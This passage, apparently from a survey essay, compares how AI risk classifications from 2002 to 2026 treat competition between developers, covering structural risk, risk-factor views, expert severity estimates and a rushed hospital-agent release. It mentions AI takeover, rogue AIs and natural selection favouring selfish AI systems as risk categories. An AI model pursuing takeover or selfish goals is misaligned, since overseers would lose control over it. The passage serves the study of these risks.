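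This scheme covers technology in general, and a race to build AI fits it poorly. The teams in the 2013 model don't want to devastate anything, so type 2a isn't quite right. Type 2b isn't right either, because there are only a few teams and each takes a large risk. Bostrom's type for technologies with a hidden danger doesn't fit, since the teams know the danger exactly. One could stretch type 2a to include leaders who knowingly accept a high chance of disaster to win.

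### The schemes compared

The last column shows where one example case would most naturally fit in each classification. In the example, a company skips tests to beat a rival, and its AI then causes a catastrophe by accident.

| Scheme | Sorted by | Where competition appears | Where the rushed accident would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | How humanity's future is lost | Named entry for value erosion; arms races as a cause within another entry | Badly programmed superintelligence |
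| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015 | Type of remedy | Discussion only | No place, since it sorts remedies |
| Yampolskiy, 2015 | When and how an AI became dangerous | Scattered remarks; no developer race | By mistake, before deployment |
| Barrett and Baum, 2016 | Conditions that must combine | A rival team as a cause within one branch; a race in passing | Failed attempts at safe goals |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | What went wrong in design or training | Nowhere | Any of the five problems |
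| *Malicious Use*, 2018 | What an attacker threatens | Named, then excluded | Outside its scope |
| Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018 | The AI's power and who causes the harm | A class, but with no developer race in the table | Rational risk-taking or interacting agents |
| Sotala, 2018 | Five features of a scenario | A cause within one branch; several AIs as an option | Release for competitive reasons |
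| Dafoe's agenda, 2018 | Area of research | Named risks and a research topic | A race that sacrifices safety |
| *Vulnerable World*, 2018 | Why a technology would be devastating | A class based on incentives, for any technology | Unclear, perhaps type 2a |

### How far competition lacked a category

Nine of the ten texts mention competition in some form. By February 2019, Bostrom's evolutionary whimper had been on a list of existential risks for 17 years. Turchin and Denkenberger had given competition a category nine months earlier, and had pointed out that regulating a single agent would not help.

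The claim is much more accurate for races between AI developers. None of the five schemes from before 2018 has a class or a named entry for such a race. They mention one, if at all, only as a reason for launching an AI early or for a remedy failing. They list accidents caused by rushing under mistakes and technical faults, and those entries describe what was wrong with the AI but not why its developers had stopped checking.

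That changed unevenly during 2018. Brundage and colleagues described the problem clearly but left it to others. Turchin and Denkenberger had the right class, but most of their examples in it were machines. Dafoe listed the race itself but had no scheme to explain how it related to accidents and misuse. I think that by the end of 2018 competition had several partial categories, but that nobody had yet offered one for AI that covered both careless races and their wider effects and had equal standing with accidents and misuse.

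## Why competition was not made a risk category of its own

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse missed a great deal, including the effects of competition. They proposed a "structural perspective" to complement it. Earlier writers also knew about races, so the article raises the question of why they had not already proposed such a perspective. It also started a continuing dispute over whether competition is a kind of risk at all.

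### The 2019 argument

In the usual division of AI risks, misuse means a person uses AI unethically, for example to fake a video of a politician. An accident means a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both ideas useful but said they tend to focus attention on the last step before the harm. Remedies then target that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. The chain of causes is often much longer, and governments could intervene earlier.

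The article's main example is a well-known account of how the First World War began, in which nobody is a villain and the technology works as planned. On this account, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. Governments that feared an attack had little time to find out what their neighbours intended, and largely defensive decisions helped to produce an enormous war. The article acknowledges that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example works better as an illustration than as proof.

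Social scientists use "structure" to mean the environment and incentives under which people act, and AI can change it. For example, AI might help one country track the submarines and missiles that another relies on for retaliation. In a crisis, the second country might then strike first, and a nuclear war could follow in which no AI system took part. AI could also lead to monopolies or erode privacy without anyone misusing it.

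Structure in turn affects AI by changing the decisions of the people who build and use it. Besides the Uber crash, the article cites Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence. Work knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents, but thought the United States might adopt them anyway if its adversaries were "operating at machine speed".

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's boldest assumption was that in many situations the danger would stay about the same if one person behaved better, even though we might expect it to fall when a terrorist loses access to a weapon or an engineer takes more care. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

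The avalanche comparison suits a crowded AI race much better than a race between two leaders. In the 2013 race model with full enmity, no information about capabilities and μ = 1, the risk of disaster with two teams is 50 percent. If one team commits to total safety and the other knows this, the other team's best reply is a safety level of about 0.82. It then wins two races in three, so the risk falls to about 12 percent. With five teams, the same commitment by one of them lowers the risk only from 80 to about 75 percent, because the careful team almost never wins.

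Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted remedies that change many people's behaviour at once. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this through regulation and liability. Between countries, no authority can impose rules, so governments have to agree on the problem and on where to draw lines, then find ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. They cite as successes the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002.

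### Did the sorting method hide competition?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe come closest to explaining the omission when they point to the focus on the last step before a disaster. Someone who sorts disasters by the person or machine that most directly caused them will rarely need a separate category for competition.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell made a related criticism in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI risks to whole societies. They objected that Yampolskiy had assumed in his 2015 table that the creators of an AI system shared a single intention. There may be no such intention when several groups build systems for different purposes and the systems interact. One of their examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many firms reduced the value of American shares by more than a trillion dollars within minutes.

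*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a later project at MIT, provides the best evidence that the sorting method matters. It collects risks from published classifications and sorts them all in two ways. By March 2026 it had 1,725 risks from 74 documents. One of the two methods sorts risks by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it came before or after deployment, and has no category for competition. About 21 percent of the risks are under "Other", which covers unclear causes as well as interactions between people and AI.

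The other scheme sorts risks by the area in which harm occurs, and "competitive dynamics" is one of its 24 subdomains. So the same researchers, using the same material, gave competition a heading in only one of their two schemes.

This doesn't prove that the sorting method kept competition from being its own category before 2019. Turchin and Denkenberger also sorted catastrophes partly by who caused them, and they added a class for several agents. Sorting by agent makes competition easy to overlook, but an author looking for it can still include it.

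### Was a race only a higher chance of a familiar accident?

Another possible explanation is that a race between developers may not produce any new kind of disaster. No early author says this, so it is an inference. In the 2013 model, the disaster is a failure of the winner's AI, and racing changes only how likely that is. An author who has listed faulty AI has therefore, in a sense, already included the result of the race, and a separate entry would count the same deaths twice.

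This would explain why the early lists treated two kinds of competition differently. In 2002, Bostrom gave the gradual loss of human values through competition its own entry. That process can happen without an accident, so nothing else on the list covered it. Careless racing, which does its damage through accidents, got no entry.

Other facts fit this explanation less well. Wars between AI systems don't require an accident either, yet writers also took a long time to give them their own heading. Turchin and Denkenberger created a class for people who knowingly take risks for profit, although such people also mainly make other disasters more likely.

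### Did the expected winner make competition seem temporary?

Anyone who expected a singleton might have seen competition as a phase that would soon end. This is also an inference, based mainly on *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom spent far more time on a single dominant AI than on multipolar outcomes.

In her notes for *Superintelligence 17*, Grace cautioned that the small space Bostrom gave multipolar scenarios probably did not reflect a broader consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important. She named Hanson as perhaps the most vocal proponent of the opposing view. One of her readers did hold something like the passing-phase view, thinking that uploads might create a highly multipolar world but that, with AI research continuing, "it wouldn't necessarily be multipolar for very long".

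The problem with this explanation is that writers' beliefs about a singleton don't match their views on the danger of competition. Bostrom thought a singleton likely, yet he listed evolutionary competition as an existential risk and co-wrote the race model. Hanson expected competition to last and found the result mostly acceptable. A short race can also matter more than a long one if the winner's AI shapes everything afterwards.

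Critch and Russell observed in *TASRA* that most research papers on extinction-level risk had studied one misaligned system. Researchers may have chosen this focus because they expected one system to end up in charge.

### Did it depend on who was reading and writing?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was for engineers, and few engineers can do anything about the incentives of a whole industry. The AI researcher David Krueger comes close to giving this explanation. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) attacked the division of existential risk ("x-risk") into accidents and misuse. But in a comment under the post, he allowed that the division had probably been a useful simplification in "Concrete Problems" if the aim was only to show that AI can cause harm without anyone misusing it.

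The intended readership may have mattered. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside usually wrote for AI researchers, but a footnote in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that they wrote it for a wide audience, and "AI race" is one of its four categories. One paper is only weak evidence, and by 2023 the idea of structural risk was four years old. Earlier texts for other readers did not give competition much more prominence. Bostrom's 2002 list was not for engineers, and "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made recommendations to policymakers but still set races aside.

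Writers' backgrounds may also have mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that social scientists, with some exceptions, especially in economics, had been slow to pay attention to AI, and that nobody could understand structural causes without their expertise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not say that this had caused the omission, but their own careers fit that explanation. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science, and Dafoe had studied why countries go to war.

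On the other hand, economic reasoning had been part of the discussion since Hanson's 1994 article, and game theory since at least 2011. Denkenberger, who helped create the class for interacting agents, is an engineer, not a social scientist. The absence of social scientists may explain why nobody had a general word for harm that comes from incentives, but the early writers understood the specific case of a race well enough to model it mathematically.

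The "Malicious Use" report deliberately left races out in 2018. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked its lead author, Miles Brundage, in the acknowledgements of their 2019 article, which suggests that the omission, at least in 2018, reflected a division of labour within one small group.

Competition seems to have been left out as a separate category mainly because of how the lists sorted risks and because their authors worried about counting harms twice. Together, these two reasons explain why the lists omit careless racing but include value erosion. The expectation of a singleton, the intended readers and the authors' training help explain particular texts, but each leaves too many others unexplained.

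### Category, risk factor or way of looking

Since 2019, authors have disagreed about how to classify competition. Hendrycks and colleagues made it one of four risk categories of equal standing: malicious use (intentional causes), AI race (environmental or structural causes), organisational risks (accidental causes) and rogue AIs (internal causes). Under "AI race" they put armies that automate warfare, companies that put profits ahead of safety, and natural selection that favours selfish AI systems. This category combines careless racing and Bostrom's evolutionary worry, which the early lists had kept separate.

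Others treat competition as a risk factor, something that makes other harms more likely without being a separate kind of harm. In the same way, smoking is one of the main causes of cancer but not a form of cancer.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes this approach by listing races among "risk amplifiers", which increase risk regardless of what an AI system can do or how it fails. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that races increase every kind of risk. If so, slowing a race should help prevent both an AI takeover and catastrophic misuse. This would be an advantage over technical measures that make AI more obedient, which could prevent a takeover but still help malicious users.

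*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is closer to Hendrycks and colleagues. It lists competitive deployment among the mechanisms that can set off a catastrophe, along with misaligned AI, harmful use and organisational failure. These mechanisms can interact, but they may have different causes and call for different safeguards.

Treating competition as a risk factor works well for careless racing but badly for the erosion of values, where competition itself causes the harm even if every system works and nobody means any harm. It also works badly for the gradual loss of human influence as organisations replace people to keep up with their rivals. The dispute has been hard to settle partly because "competition" covers both kinds of case.

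Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argued that structure is mainly a perspective on risks, not a fixed list of them. On this view, any risk can be looked at structurally, so it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, though one can sensibly ask how much a particular risk owes to people's incentives and how far better incentives would reduce it.

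In one of their examples, researchers who need to publish may spread the techniques for building a language model, and somebody may then use such a model to produce misinformation on a huge scale. Both the incentive to publish and the user's malice contribute to the harm.

Clarke later reconsidered, writing in a comment under the post that the concept mostly introduced "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". He thought the important point was simply that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a mixture of all three. One could name each harm after whichever cause contributed most, but it is unclear how anyone would measure that.

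The objection is strong against attempts to divide AI risk into three shares that add up to 100 percent, but weaker against the 2019 article, which proposed only that analysts also consider incentives.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tried to make the concept of structural risk more precise. He separated structural risks that begin with social conditions from those that begin with an AI system, and added a class for feedback loops between the two. He admitted this was "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". He also thought most AI risks have structural underpinnings, which would make the label "structural" of little use for telling them apart.

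### Is a foreseeable failure an accident?

Krueger thought the split between accidents and misuse was harmful. He argued that "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable, which absolves the people who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He expected most of the danger to come from people who are somewhat selfish, rather than unlucky or wicked, and so willing to accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural in this way, like the risk from climate change.

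In a comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed about the wording. He pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds much more as though no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he feared that if people thought of the problem as developers' carelessness, they would ask for more care and overlook the incentives that discourage it.

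Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, defended the distinction between outcomes that an AI's makers wanted and outcomes they didn't. People new to the subject tend to assume that warnings about AI are about villains, and he had found this assumption very hard to correct. Still, he agreed that accident and misuse were poor categories for existential risk. He imagined a war in which each side's AI tries to win, as its generals want, and everyone dies in the crossfire.

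The law places known side effects, recklessness (taking a known risk) and negligence (missing a risk one should have known about) between intent and pure accident, as a commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post noted. These grades of blame fit the race literature well. The teams in the 2013 model know the exact probability of disaster and go ahead, which is recklessness. In Shulman and Armstrong's selection effect, the leader is whoever has most underestimated the danger, which is negligence at worst.

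But grades of blame still apply to one developer at a time, so they can't account for each team being reckless partly because the others are.

### Competition in two large reviews

In the MIT repository, competitive dynamics belongs to the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, near inequality and governance failure. The entry covers developers or states that rush in an AI race and so become more likely to release unsafe systems, but it does not cover values eroding over time. Researchers already use it in other work, such as *Unmitigated?* (2026), which uses it to sort what large companies say about AI risks. One publisher warned that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive.

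Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. Competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments took no extra precautions.

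If competition is its own category, estimates like this can count the same danger twice. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rushed and misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. One expert might count it under competitive dynamics and another under misalignment, and anyone who added the two figures would get 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some categories overlap, and they did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. Their experts also said that race pressures enable the most severe of the other risks, which is again the view of competition as a risk factor.

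With pragmatic precautions, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7 percent. This was a larger proportional fall than for dangerous capabilities, which went from 21.5 to 12 percent. Some of the improvement may come from the scenario's assumption that organisations and governments make sensible efforts, since the main difficulty in a race is getting rivals to make those efforts together. Different groups of experts also rated different risks, because people answered only where they had relevant knowledge. The larger fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that races are easier to fix.

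The other large review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has no separate category for competition. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are those that result from the widespread deployment of AI, and the report covers two of them, effects on jobs and on human autonomy. A race could cause a disaster long before AI was widely deployed, so it doesn't fit in that category.

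Competition appears instead in the chapter on managing risks, which says that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of precautions. This is close to treating competition as a risk factor, but a reader who reads only the list of risks will not find races on it.

### One rushed release under each scheme

Suppose a company plans to test a new AI agent for six weeks but releases it after one because a rival has announced a launch. Hospitals use the agent to manage prescriptions. It confuses doses because of a fault that the remaining tests would have caught, and patients die.

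Some schemes in the table come with their own remedies. For the two-way split, the MIT repository and the risk-factor view, the last column instead gives the remedies that each classification most naturally suggests.

| Scheme | Where the case goes | Remedies it brings into view |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or misuse | Accident | More careful engineers, more robust and interpretable systems |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | An accident with structural causes | Regulation, liability and norms that bind all developers |
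| *TASRA* | "Worse than expected", or "willful indifference" if managers knew the danger | Better methods of alignment, or outside audits and industry standards |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race, with some organisational risk | Safety regulation, international coordination and public control, plus a better safety culture |
| Kilian | A structural cause that comes before the failure | Scenario mapping, simulation and more adaptable institutions |
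| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Unintentional, after deployment, caused by a human or an AI | Checks on the release decision or on the agent |
| Slattery and colleagues, by area | Competitive dynamics, or failures of AI systems | Limits on racing, or better testing |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | A failure that a race made more likely | Anything that slows the race |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Evaluations, incident reports and layers of safeguards |

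The schemes differ less on the facts than on whom to approach. An accident investigator would go to the company, find the fault and recommend the missing five weeks of tests, which would have saved these patients. But if the company follows that advice alone, its rival launches first, and hospitals may buy an agent that has had even less testing. A regulator who required six weeks of tests from both companies would remove the reason to stop testing early. The regulator would still need the accident investigator's findings to know which tests to require.
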